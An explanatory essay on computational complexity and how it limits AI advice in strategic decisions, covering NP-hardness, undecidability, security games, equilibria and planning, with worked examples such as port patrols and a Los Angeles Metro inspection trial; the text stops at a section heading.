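# Computational intractability and the limits of AI advice in strategic decisions

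## Intractable problems, impossible problems and what counts as a reliable answer

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory computers need to solve problems. It grew out of an older question, which Alan Turing and other logicians answered in the 1930s, about what a computer can solve given unlimited time. Aaronson (2011) observes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that almost every problem people actually want to solve is solvable in that sense, so the more practical question is which problems a computer can solve in a feasible time. The answer also determines how much strategic advice anyone can expect from an AI system. Placing scarce defences, scheduling forces and planning against a rival all contain problems for which every known method that always works would, on large cases, finish too late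 to inform the decision.

In complexity theory, a problem is a general question with blanks in it, and an instance fills in the blanks. An example of a problem is "Given a list of sites, a list of possible patrol posts and the sites that each post covers, can a given number of posts cover every site?" One instance is a particular stretch of coast with 300 sites, 100 possible posts and money for twelve. Difficulty is a property of problems rather than instances, because a single instance has one fixed answer, which a two-line program could print very quickly. The difficulty is in finding a fast method that works for any coast.

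### How running time grows

Complexity theorists study how the number of steps a method takes grows with the size of its input, $n$. Doubling the input quadruples the work for a method that takes $n^2$ steps, while adding a single item is enough to double the work for one that takes $2^n$. They call a method efficient if its steps grow no faster than some fixed power of $n$ (polynomial time), and inefficient if they grow like $2^n$ (exponential time). Aaronson compares the difference to that between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. He concedes that the distinction is crude, since a method taking $1.00000001^n$ steps would be faster than one taking $n^{10000}$ on any input of realistic size, but such running times rarely occur.

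The standard example of a hard problem is 3-SAT. An instance consists of some yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions, each with at most three ways to satisfy it, such as "station a ship at the strait, or close the harbour, or keep the convoy at home". The problem is to decide whether any set of choices meets all the conditions. The obvious method is brute force, which tries all $2^n$ combinations of $n$ choices.

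Suppose a machine tests $10^{18}$ combinations a second. This is generous, because testing one combination takes many arithmetic operations, and the fastest computer in the November 2026 ranking, LineShine in Shenzhen, performs $2.198 \times 10^{18}$ operations a second, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

| Yes-or-no choices | Combinations | Time at $10^{18}$ a second | Time on a machine a million times faster |
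|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ | about 1 second | about a millionth of a second |
| 80 | $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ | 14 days | about 1 second |
| 100 | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | 40,000 years | 15 days |
| 120 | $1.3 \times 10^{36}$ | 42 billion years | 42,000 years |

Adding 20 choices multiplies the number of combinations by about a million, so a machine a million times faster can handle only about 20 more choices in the same time. With a method that takes $n^3$ steps, the same speedup would allow inputs 100 times as large.

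Brute force is rarely the best method. Researchers have found faster ones for many classic hard problems, as *An Invitation to “Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems”* (2026) recounts. Long before any AI system contributed, they had methods for 3-SAT with a proved running time of roughly $1.31^n$ steps. At that rate, 100 choices take well under a second, and about 260 choices take 40,000 years. The figures in the table therefore apply only to exhaustive search, but an exponential method with a smaller base also becomes impractical at a larger number of choices.

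In October 2026 the theory of 3-SAT changed, though little has changed so far for anyone with an actual instance to solve. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method, discovered by an AI model, whose running time eventually grows more slowly than $c^n$ for every fixed $c$ above 1. OpenAI had announced a similar result the day before. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider (2026) calculated from OpenAI's parameters that its algorithm remains an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses (conditions), which includes every input that could fit in a computer's memory.

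### Reductions and the main classes

Most knowledge about hard problems is comparative, and the tool for comparing them is the reduction. A reduction is a quick way to rewrite any instance of one problem as an instance of another with the same answer. For example, the problem of colouring a map with red, green and blue so that no two neighbours match can be reduced to 3-SAT. Each country gets three yes-or-no choices ("this country is red", and likewise for green and blue) and one condition, that at least one of the three holds. Each border gets three conditions: the two neighbours are not both red, not both green, and not both blue. A map with 50 countries and 120 borders becomes a 3-SAT instance with 150 choices and 410 conditions, and any solution to it gives a colouring of the map.

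A fast method for 3-SAT would therefore also give a fast method for colouring maps, so 3-SAT is at least as hard as map colouring. The direction of the rewriting is easy to get backwards. To show that a new planning problem is hard, one has to rewrite 3-SAT as the planning problem, because rewriting in the other direction shows only that a 3-SAT solver could solve the planning problem.

Computer scientists sort problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. One example is whether a convoy can drive from the depot to the port in under six hours, because fast methods exist for finding shortest routes.

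NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that anyone can check quickly. The patrol-post problem is in NP because someone who names twelve posts can convince a sceptic by ticking the sites off a list. No comparable proof is known for when the answer is "no". Every problem in P is also in NP. Nearly all specialists expect that NP also contains problems outside P, but this question, known as P versus NP, is still open as of December 2026.

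A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so an efficient method for solving it would yield efficient methods for all of them. NP-hard problems that are also in NP, such as 3-SAT, are called NP-complete. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, and counts tens of thousands of problems that reduce to each other in this way. The travelling salesperson problem shows why the wider term "NP-hard" is useful. Deciding whether some tour of a set of cities is shorter than 500 kilometres is in NP, because a short enough tour proves that the answer is yes. Finding the shortest tour is NP-hard, but a tour by itself does not prove that no shorter one exists.

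No one has proved that NP-hardness makes exponential time necessary, though people often assume it does. *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI*, an essay that finds such problems in suitcase packing, wedding seating and exam timetables, makes this assumption. NP-hardness is a warning about how quickly the work can grow as a problem gets larger, and small instances are often easy. The essay's example of a driver with eight errands is too small to show the difficulty, because eight stops allow only 40,320 orders, which a phone can compare in an instant. Fifteen stops allow more than a trillion.

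PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical example is deciding whether a player can force a win in a game such as Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The player needs a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on to a win. A program can explore these lines of play one at a time and reuse the same memory for each, but the number of lines grows exponentially with the size of the board.

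EXPTIME is the class of problems that can be solved in exponential time. Chess on an $n \times n$ board, with no limit on the length of the game, is as hard as any problem in this class. As Aaronson explains, Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965 that some problems in EXPTIME lie outside P, so no polynomial-time method for generalised chess can exist. Each of the four classes contains the one before it, but P and EXPTIME are the only two that anyone has proved to be different. The theorem does not directly apply to ordinary chess, because the board has a fixed size.

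### Why an AI system is bound too

An AI system is an algorithm running on a computer. A language model turns text into numbers, does a finite amount of arithmetic on them, produces a piece of text and repeats. If such a system could solve every instance of 3-SAT in polynomial time, that arithmetic would be a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT, and P would equal NP. The same is true if the system writes new programs, calls a specialised solver or consists of a thousand cooperating agents, because the steps taken by every program, solver and agent count as part of the same computation.

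The argument assumes that intelligent behaviour which achieves its goals is computable, a premise Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) state openly in *Impossibility Results in AI*, their survey of limits on AI. Someone could reject this premise and hold that minds do something no computer can. Aaronson considers this possibility and finds no reason to think that people solve NP-complete problems efficiently. If they could, they should also be able to split enormous numbers into prime factors, but people are worse at this than computers.

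Quantum computers are not known to solve these problems efficiently either. The best general quantum search method, Grover's algorithm, needs about $2^{n/2}$ steps for $n$ choices, where brute force needs $2^n$. Searching 100 choices would therefore take about as many steps as brute force needs for 50, which is a huge gain, but 200 choices would still take as many as brute force needs for 100. Aaronson proposes as a working assumption that no physical device can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. This assumption is stronger than the claim that P differs from NP, and both are unproved.

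Intelligence helps in choosing a method. Aaronson's example is a logical formula stating that 1,001 pigeons fit into 1,000 holes with no two sharing. A person sees at once that this is impossible, while the standard solvers of 2011 would have tried one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps. An AI system that notices such a pattern can skip the search. Readers of the essay on everyday NP-hard problems similarly objected that a language model asked to pack a suitcase need only recognise the type of problem and pass it to a solver, and that a traveller will be content with a good packing even if it isn't the best possible one. Both points are sound, but they concern particular instances and relaxed goals, so they don't remove the limit on solving every instance exactly.

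### Four reasons for having no answer

Suppose a port authority asks an AI adviser for help with security and gets no usable answer. This has four possible explanations, and they call for different remedies.

The problem may be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly on every instance, however long it runs. The classic example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Turing's argument starts by supposing that an algorithm H always answers this correctly. Then one could write a program D that takes any program's text, uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input, and does the opposite. If D is given its own text, it runs forever if it stops and stops if it runs forever. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of what programs compute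 that some programs have and others lack. No tool can therefore determine for the authority, for every piece of software, whether it will ever misbehave. Brcic and Yampolskiy list a version of this result for AI, that no procedure can recognise every harmful program in advance.

When a question about programs is undecidable, no single method can answer it correctly for every program. Engineers still verify particular programs, and a time limit can make the question decidable. For example, one could determine whether a program misbehaves within a million steps on some 100-bit input by trying every input, but there are $2^{100}$ of them, which is too many to try in practice.

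The question then falls under the second explanation, intractability, in which a correct method exists but would take too long. Kurt Gödel drew the same distinction between impossible and intractable problems in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. No algorithm can sort all mathematical statements into provable and unprovable, but an algorithm can check whether a statement has a proof of at most $n$ symbols by trying every string up to that length. Aaronson remarks that for $n = 1000$, the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation before the search finishes. The authority's patrol-post problem is also intractable if the coast is long enough.

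Some questions can't be answered reliably because the facts are missing. The authority may want to know which site a smuggling ring will try next, and the answer may depend on a conversation that no one overheard. Brcic and Yampolskiy collect formal examples of this problem. When different inner states of a system produce the same outward signals, no amount of data can distinguish them, and when players are unsure of each other's payoffs, even perfectly rational play can be impossible to predict. Missing information also limits forecasts of chaotic systems such as the weather. If a small measurement error doubles every day, each further day of forecast needs measurements twice as precise, which a faster computer can't provide.

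Finally, the goal may be unspecified. "Protect the port" does not specify how many delayed ships are worth one intercepted cargo. Where several parties have a say, Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that, with three or more options, no rule for merging individual rankings into a group ranking satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. Inferring the goal from past decisions also requires further assumptions, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of aims and planning mistakes. Brcic and Yampolskiy include a proof that even preferring the simplest explanation does not single out the right one.

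A decision may be hard because facts are missing, which requires better intelligence, or because the goal is unclear, which requires someone with the authority to choose. A problem is intractable when the facts are available, the goal is fixed and a correct method is known, but computing the answer would take too long to be practical.

### Three grades of reliance

The harm intractability does depends on what the user needs from the adviser. The strictest standard is a correct answer to every instance before the deadline. Route-finding software comes close because the problem it solves is in P. If P differs from NP, no polynomial-time method can meet this standard for an NP-hard problem once instances are large enough.

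A weaker standard is to be usually right on the instances that come up in practice. NP-hardness does not rule this out, because it concerns the worst case. Fortnow notes that P could differ from NP while solvers and neural networks "work just fine on the problems we actually care about". Aaronson agrees but adds that almost all complexity theorists believe some problems in NP are also hard on average, a belief on which modern cryptography relies. Evidence that a system is usually right comes from testing. That evidence holds only as long as new instances resemble the tested ones, and a smuggler who studies the patrols has every reason to make them differ.

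The remaining standard allows the adviser to give no answer, but any answer it gives must be right and come with a certificate, which is extra information that lets the user confirm the answer with far less work than it took to find. If the adviser names twelve posts, the port authority can go through its list of sites and check that the plan covers them all, without having to trust the software. If the adviser returns no plan, the authority learns very little, because twelve posts may be too few or the search may have missed a set of twelve that would work.

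## How hard it is to compute a strategy against an opponent

In the patrol-post problem, whether twelve posts cover every site on the coast doesn't depend on what anyone else does. But if a smuggler watches the patrols before choosing where to land, the value of a patrol plan depends on how the smuggler responds to it. Game theory is the mathematical study of such situations. A laptop can compute a best strategy for some of them in seconds, but for others no polynomial-time method can exist. The difficulty depends on whether the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, how many options each side has, how long the contest lasts and what each side can see.

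### A game with two sites

Suppose a defender has one guard for two sites, a terminal worth 3 and a warehouse worth 1. An attacker strikes one site, and neither side sees the other's choice in advance. A strike on the guarded site achieves nothing. A strike on the unguarded site costs the defender its full value, and the attacker gains the same amount. This makes it a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. The defender's losses are:

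| | Attacker strikes the terminal | Attacker strikes the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guards the terminal | 0 | 1 |
| Defender guards the warehouse | 3 | 0 |

A defender that always guards the terminal will lose the warehouse, a loss of 1. It can do better by choosing at random. If it guards the terminal with probability $p$, its expected loss is $3(1-p)$ when the attacker strikes the terminal and $p$ when the attacker strikes the warehouse. Raising $p$ lowers the first loss and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at $p = 3/4$. The expected loss is then 3/4 wherever the attacker strikes. Guarding the terminal with probability 3/4 is the defender's maximin strategy, meaning the strategy with the best expected result it can guarantee against any opponent.

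The attacker can reason in the same way. If it strikes the terminal with probability $q$, it gains $1-q$ on average when the guard is at the terminal and $3q$ when the guard is at the warehouse. These are equal at $q = 1/4$, so the attacker then expects to gain 3/4 wherever the guard is. The terminal is the more valuable site, but the attacker strikes it only a quarter of the time because the guard is usually there.

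The defender can hold its expected loss to 3/4, and the attacker can make sure that it is at least 3/4, so neither can hope for better against a competent opponent. John von Neumann proved in the 1920s that the two guarantees meet in every zero-sum game with finitely many options. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, state this minimax theorem for a table $A$ of the defender's payoffs as

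$$\max_p \min_q \; p^{\top} A q \;=\; \min_q \max_p \; p^{\top} A q,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are lists of the probabilities that each side gives to its options. On the left, the defender picks its probabilities and the attacker replies knowing them. On the right, the attacker goes first. Since the two sides of the equation are equal, a defender that plays its maximin strategy loses nothing if the attacker learns the probabilities, as long as the attacker can't see where the guard is today.

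Other strategies are less safe. A defender that splits its guard's time equally loses 1.5 on average to an attacker that always strikes the terminal. A strategy's exploitability is how much more the defender loses on average, against an opponent that knows the strategy and replies as well as possible, than the smallest average loss it could have guaranteed. The equal split has an exploitability of 3/4.

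The same method works for a table of any size. The unknowns are one probability for each of the defender's options and a number $v$, the loss the defender wants to guarantee. For the two sites, the defender minimizes $v$ while keeping $3(1-p) \le v$ and $p \le v$. A bigger table has one such condition for each of the attacker's options. The conditions involve only sums of fixed multiples of the unknowns, which makes the problem a linear program. Mathematicians have known polynomial-time algorithms for linear programs since 1979. A table with 1,000 options on each side has about 1,000 unknowns and 1,000 conditions, which a laptop can solve routinely.

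Mattsson and colleagues prove, however, that solving such tables is among the hardest problems in P, even if the table has no ties or other special coincidences. Complexity theorists conjecture that these problems are inherently sequential, meaning that dividing the work among a huge number of processors would not make it dramatically faster.

### When the table is too large to write out

With 100 sites and 10 guards, each of whom can protect any site, the defender has about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ possible allocations. A table with a row for each allocation and a column for each site would have $1.7 \times 10^{15}$ entries. With 20 guards, the number of rows rises to $5.4 \times 10^{20}$. Linear programming takes time polynomial in the size of the table, but the table grows exponentially with the number of guards, so this approach is impractical unless there is a shorter way to describe the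 game.

Security games, which model guards and patrols, often have a compact description. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (Xu, 2016) shows that both sides' expected payoffs depend only on each site's coverage, the probability that it has a guard. If a site is worth $v_i$ and has coverage $x_i$, the defender loses $v_i(1-x_i)$ on average when it is attacked, no matter which combinations of guards produce that coverage. With 10 guards and 100 sites, 100 coverages that add up to at most 10 replace the $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ rows needed to list every placement of the guards.

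The zero-sum case can be solved by hand. To limit the loss from any strike to $L$, the defender must give each site worth $v_i > L$ a coverage of at least $1 - L/v_i$. The best $L$ is the smallest for which these coverages add up to at most the number of guards. For the terminal and the warehouse, $(1 - L/3) + (1 - L) = 1$ gives $L = 3/4$, as before.

The defender still has to turn coverages into daily rosters. If the guards are interchangeable, the defender can lay the 100 coverages end to end as stretches of a line ten units long. Each day the defender draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and guards the sites whose stretches contain $u$, $u+1$, $u+2$ and so on up to $u+9$. No stretch is longer than one unit, so no site gets two guards, and each site's chance of getting one equals the length of its stretch. If the guards differ in which sites they can reach, Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr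 (2010), in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, use a theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann to split the probabilities into a lottery over valid rosters in polynomial time. Some best strategy always uses at most one more roster than there are sites, which in this example means at most 101 rosters out of $1.7 \times 10^{13}$.

### Where schedules make the problem hard

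The shortcut can fail if one guard covers several sites. The standard example is the US Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on passenger flights. A marshal who flies out must fly back, so each assignment covers at least two flights.

Korzhyk and colleagues illustrate the problem with two outbound flights, O1 and O2, and two return flights, R1 and R2. One marshal can fly O1 and R1 or O2 and R2. The other can fly O1 and R2 or O2 and R1. If each marshal takes each of their two trips half the time, the probabilities for each flight add up to 1, which suggests that every flight always has a marshal. But any trip by one marshal shares a flight with any trip by the other, so together they cover only three of the four flights each day. If all four flights are covered equally, each can have a marshal at most 3/4 of the time. A program that works only with the summed probabilities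 would wrongly report full coverage.

No clever repair will fix this in general, unless P equals NP. Korzhyk and colleagues worked out which cases are easy:

| Sites that one guard can cover at once | Interchangeable guards | Guards with different possible assignments |
|---|---|---|
| One | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Two | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Three or more | NP-hard | NP-hard |

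The hardness results hold even for zero-sum games. For groups of three, the proof is a reduction from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the triples in a list cover every site in a collection exactly once. In the corresponding game, all sites are equally valuable, each guard can cover any listed triple, and there is one guard for every three sites. The defender can reduce its expected loss to zero only if every site always has a guard. With so few guards, this requires triples that cover all the sites without overlapping.

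Xu found a general rule behind these cases, which involves the problem of finding the single roster that covers the greatest total weight when each site has an arbitrary weight. For any given set of possible rosters, this problem can be solved in polynomial time if and only if the zero-sum games with those rosters can be.

A practical method is also based on one direction of the rule. The defender starts with a few rosters and solves the small game they form. The attacker's strategy in that game and the sites' values determine a weight for each site, and the defender looks for the roster that does best against those weights. If this roster improves on the ones already in the game, the defender adds it and solves the game again. Otherwise, the defender stops. The defender never needs the full list of rosters, but must find a good answer to the roster problem at every step.

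Xu's rule lets us classify applications as easy or hard by their rosters. Assigning police stations to nearby sites is easy, and so is routing patrol boats around moving ferries if a route's value is the sum of the values of the places and times it visits. Scheduling air marshals is NP-hard in general, as is screening airport passengers when each check uses several pieces of equipment with limited capacity. A game with a hard set of rosters can still be easy to solve for particular payoffs. In one of Xu's examples, roads join every pair of junctions, an officer at a junction watches all the roads that meet there, and every road is equally valuable. Choosing the junctions at random is then a best strategy by symmetry, although the roster problem with arbitrary weights is NP-hard.

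Hardness can also appear with only two sites. Mattsson and colleagues describe a game in which a defender divides guards of different strengths between two sites, and an attacker strikes one site with half the guards' total strength. The stronger side at that site wins 1 from the other. A tie goes to the defender at one site and is decided by a coin toss at the other. The attacker should strike the coin-toss site two thirds of the time if the guards can be split into two equally strong teams, and half the time if they can't. Guards with strengths 3, 5, 7 and 9 can be split equally (3 and 9 against 5 and 7), but replacing the 9 with an 11 makes an equal split impossible. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is NP-complete, so the attacker has no known polynomial-time way to find its best strategy in every such game.

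### A field trial on the Los Angeles Metro

Xu lists the police at Los Angeles International Airport, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshal Service among the users of security games. The benefit is hard to measure because attacks on airports and ports are rare. Fare evasion is common enough to count. In *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues (2014) tested a system for scheduling ticket inspections on the Los Angeles Metro, which had about 300,000 riders a day and no ticket barriers.

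An earlier version had produced fixed schedules, which were disrupted in four of five trials by interruptions such as writing a citation. An officer who missed a train had no instructions for the rest of the shift. The new version computed what to do next at each place and time, and a phone app gave officers a new schedule after each delay. Listing every such plan would have been infeasible, so the researchers worked with the probability of each move at each place and time, much as security games use coverages in place of rosters. This reduced the task to an optimisation problem of polynomial size.

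The trial lasted 21 days. The officers followed the computed schedules on 11 days and schedules drawn uniformly at random on the other 10:

| Average per 30 minutes | Computed schedules | Random schedules |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Fare evaders caught | 15.52 | 9.55 |

The officers caught about 60 percent more evaders on the computed schedules, even though they used their own judgement to depart from the schedule on eight of the ten days with random schedules. However, they caught about 16 evaders per 100 passengers checked with both kinds of schedule, so nearly all of the gain came from checking more people. The computed schedules used ridership figures and timetables to send officers where the passengers were.

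That is a benefit, but weak evidence for the game-theoretic part of the system, which is meant to cope with opponents who adapt. Delle Fave and colleagues did not have time to test the obvious alternative of posting officers at the busiest stations every day. They expected riders to learn such a pattern eventually, but a trial of a few weeks was too short to show whether they would.

### Committing to a strategy

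Attackers and defenders rarely have exactly opposite values, so the game between them is usually not zero-sum. A thief may want the cargo that is easiest to sell, while the port authority cares most about its fuel depot. In such games, it matters whether one side can commit to a strategy that the other sees before responding. Patrols often involve this kind of commitment, because an attacker can watch them for weeks. A Stackelberg strategy is the best strategy to commit to.

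Korzhyk and colleagues illustrate the value of commitment with the following game, in which each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's:

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Without commitment, the leader should play up, because up gives it a higher payoff whatever the follower does. The follower then plays left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader can commit to down, the follower plays right and the leader gets 3. If the leader commits to a coin toss between up and down, the follower is indifferent between left and right, and the leader gets 3.5 on average if the follower chooses right. To avoid relying on that tie, the leader can play down slightly more than half the time and get almost as much.

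Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2006 that Stackelberg strategies for any two-player table can be found in polynomial time. Their method considers each possible reply in turn and uses a linear program to find the leader's best strategy among those that make this reply the follower's best choice. In the example, right is a best reply if the leader plays up at most half the time, and the leader's best result is then 3.5. Left is a best reply if the leader plays up at least half the time, and the leader's best result is then 2. Since 3.5 is higher, the leader commits to the coin toss.

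Computing a strategy is much harder when there are several types of attacker. The port authority might know only how likely it is to face a thief, a smuggler or a saboteur, and have to choose one patrol strategy for all three. The method then has to consider combinations of replies, one from each type. With 10 sites there are 1,000 combinations for 3 types of attacker and $10^{20}$ for 20 types. *Catcher-Evader Games* (2016) proves that the problem is NP-hard even if each attacker can strike only one site. The original model for Los Angeles airport had several types of attacker, but Korzhyk and colleagues note that the application was small enough for a computer to list every strategy.

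No one knows how hard the same problem is if the defender can't commit to a strategy. *Open problem* (Conitzer, 2026) describes an algorithm that seems fast for simple security games with several attacker types, but no one has proved that it always runs in polynomial time.

### Finding a Nash equilibrium

Where neither side can commit, the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one if players may choose at random, but his proof does not give a fast way to find one.

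In a two-player game, the hard part is finding which options each side uses at all. Once those are known, linear programming can find the probability that each side plays each one. With 10 options on each side, there are about a million combinations to try. With 50 on each side, there are about $10^{30}$. Better methods exist, but every known method takes exponential time on some games.

Christos Papadimitriou introduced the class PPAD in the early 1990s for search problems like finding a Nash equilibrium, in which a particular kind of argument guarantees that a solution exists. NP-completeness is the wrong way to describe the difficulty of finding an equilibrium because, as Aaronson explains, NP consists of yes-or-no problems, and the answer to "Does this game have a Nash equilibrium?" is always yes.

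The argument is like a walk through a building with $2^{100}$ numbered rooms joined by one-way corridors. Each room has at most one corridor leading in and at most one leading out, and a short program gives the neighbours of any room. Room 0 has a corridor out but none in. Someone who starts there and keeps walking can never return to an earlier room, because that room would need another corridor leading in. The building is finite, so the walk must end at a room with no corridor out. The task is to find any room other than room 0 that has only one corridor. The walk always leads to one, but it could take about $10^{30}$ steps, and no one knows a shortcut that works for every such building.

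PPAD is the class of search problems that reduce to this one, and a problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if every other problem in the class reduces to it. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts the proof that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved it for four players, and Chen and Deng soon proved it for two. The proof turns the program that describes the corridors into a game. The players' probabilities in any equilibrium of this game carry out the program's logical operations, so anyone who finds an equilibrium can read off a solution to the original problem.

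An adviser with a fast method for every two-player game would therefore have a fast method for every problem in PPAD. Most specialists doubt that such a method exists, but no one has proved that it doesn't. The difficulty is not limited to rare cases that depend on exact payoffs. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) shows that small random changes to the payoffs do not make the problem easy on average, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of PPAD in polynomial time. Under a similar assumption, it also rules out a method that gets arbitrarily close to an equilibrium with only a modest increase in running time, although looser approximations can be easier.

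This also weakens equilibrium as a prediction. If no feasible computation can find an equilibrium of a large game, there is little reason to expect real rivals to reach one. Economists can object that worst-case results are weak evidence about actual markets or conflicts. Aaronson replies that the same objection applies to the theorem that equilibria exist, and that anyone who thinks that theorem is relevant to economic debates should also care how hard equilibria are to find.

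### When there are several equilibria

Computing an equilibrium may not be enough to give good advice. Suppose two rival states each decide whether to send a ship into a disputed channel. The payoffs are:

| | State B enters | State B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| State A enters | −5, −5 | 2, 0 |
| State A stays out | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

This game has three equilibria: State A enters and B stays out, B enters and A stays out, or each enters with probability 1/6. Anyone can find all three by hand. But if each state's adviser recommends the equilibrium that is best for its own client, both ships enter and both states lose 5. Each state's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and that expectation may depend on past behaviour, a treaty or a telephone call. More computation on the same table of payoffs can't supply this information.

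A rule such as "choose the equilibrium with the highest total payoff" would narrow the choice, but both sides would have to accept it. It can also make the computation harder. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that finding the best equilibrium of a two-player payoff table is NP-hard for any reasonable definition of "best".

Zero-sum games avoid the problem of choosing among equilibria, because each side can play its part of any equilibrium and the result is still an equilibrium with the same expected payoffs. Xu explains that security games with one type of attacker keep much of this convenience even if they are not zero-sum, because the two sides' equilibrium strategies can be freely combined. A defender therefore doesn't need to guess which equilibrium the attacker has in mind. Conitzer reports that the same appears to hold for simple security games with several attacker types, apart from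 cases with exceptional payoffs, and credits the result to the AI model ChatGPT-6 Astra.

### Long plans and long games

In the problems so far, each side makes a single choice. Many strategic problems involve a sequence of actions, and these problems can be hard to solve even without an opponent.

In the standard version of planning, a list of facts describes the situation ("the crane is at berth 2", "container 7 is on the ship"), and each action changes some of them. The problem is to decide whether any sequence of actions reaches a goal. With $n$ yes-or-no facts there are up to $2^n$ situations, and the shortest plan may have to pass through a large share of them. Suppose a crane has to move 20 containers, stacked by weight with the heaviest at the bottom, to a new place. It can move only one container at a time, use one spare place and never put a heavier container on a lighter one. The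 shortest solution to this puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, takes 1,048,575 moves, and each extra container doubles the number and adds one. A simple rule gives the next move at each step, but the puzzle shows that a problem with a short description can require a very long plan.

Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that planning of this kind is PSPACE-complete. A program can solve it with a modest amount of memory by searching for a halfway point. To find out whether a plan of at most $2^k$ steps exists, it tries every situation as the midpoint and checks whether each half can be done in at most $2^{k-1}$ steps. It splits those halves in the same way and reuses the memory after each attempt. This takes an enormous amount of time. If only plans of polynomial length are allowed, the problem is in NP, because the plan itself is then a proof short enough to check.

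Alternating moves with an opponent can make even short games this hard. Hex is also PSPACE-complete, although a game on an $n \times n$ board lasts at most $n^2$ moves because each move permanently fills a cell.

Chess pieces, by contrast, can move back and forth, so the number of moves needed to force a win in generalised chess may grow exponentially with the size of the board. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the generalised game is EXPTIME-complete. It can always be solved by working backwards from the checkmates and marking each position as won, lost or drawn. Computers have done this for ordinary chess with up to seven pieces on the board, and some of the forced wins they found take more than 500 moves. Limiting the generalised game to a polynomial number of moves would put it in PSPACE.

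### Acting on partial information

Hidden information does not always make a game harder in this sense. If each player remembers what it has seen and done, linear programming can find a best strategy for a two-player zero-sum game such as poker in time polynomial in the number of possible lines of play. But that number grows exponentially with the game's length, so this guarantee has the same weakness as the one for large tables.

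Partial information adds more difficulty when a problem has a compact description. A planner that faces chance events instead of an opponent can find the best policy in time polynomial in the number of situations, if it always knows the current situation. If it sees only clues, the right action may depend on everything it has seen so far. Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning a limited number of steps ahead is then PSPACE-complete.

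Computing a strategy is harder still for a team whose members see different things and can't share what they see. Suppose two patrol boats are searching for a smuggler under radio silence. At each of ten steps, each boat chooses one of two actions and then gets one of two signals from its sensors. Over the ten steps, a boat could have to act after any of 1,023 different signal histories. A rule picks an action for each history, so each boat has $2^{1023}$ possible rules, or about $10^{308}$. The boats can't work out their rules separately, because the best action for one depends on what the other would do after every signal it might have received.

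Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that this kind of team planning is NEXP-complete, even for two members who want exactly the same thing. NEXP is like NP, except that the proof of a "yes" answer may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. The class contains EXPTIME, so no polynomial-time method can solve the team's problem. If a radio link let the boats share every observation freely, they could plan as a single decision-maker, and the problem would drop back to PSPACE.

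A strategy must also be practical to follow once found. *Computationally Feasible Strategies* (Dima and Jamroga, 2023) treats a strategy as a program that reads what a player has observed and outputs the next action, and requires one general program to work for a whole family of games of increasing size. The paper proves that players limited to polynomial-time programs can achieve strictly less than players allowed exponential time. A player who has to choose each move quickly may therefore be unable to use a winning strategy even when one exists. In general, no algorithm can decide whether a player has a winning strategy that runs within a given time limit, even under severe restrictions on the games.

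The table below lists the main problems in this section and the feature that determines the difficulty of each.

| Problem | Feature that determines the difficulty | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum game given as a table | Every option is listed and interests are exactly opposed | P |
| Security game with one site per guard | Coverages replace the list of rosters | P |
| Security game with three or more sites per guard | Assignments overlap | NP-hard |
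| Commitment against one attacker, given as a table | One linear program for each reply | P |
| Commitment against several attacker types | One strategy must suit many combinations of replies | NP-hard |
| Any Nash equilibrium of a two-player table | Interests are not exactly opposed | PPAD-complete |
| Best Nash equilibrium of a two-player table | Equilibria must be compared | NP-hard |
| Planning without an opponent | The shortest plan may be exponentially long | PSPACE-complete |
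| Hex on an $n \times n$ board | Every reply needs an answer, but the game is short | PSPACE-complete |
| Chess on an $n \times n$ board | Every reply needs an answer, and the game may be exponentially long | EXPTIME-complete |
| Team planning without communication | Each member acts on different partial information | NEXP-complete |

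## Why finding one weakness and ruling out all of them differ in difficulty

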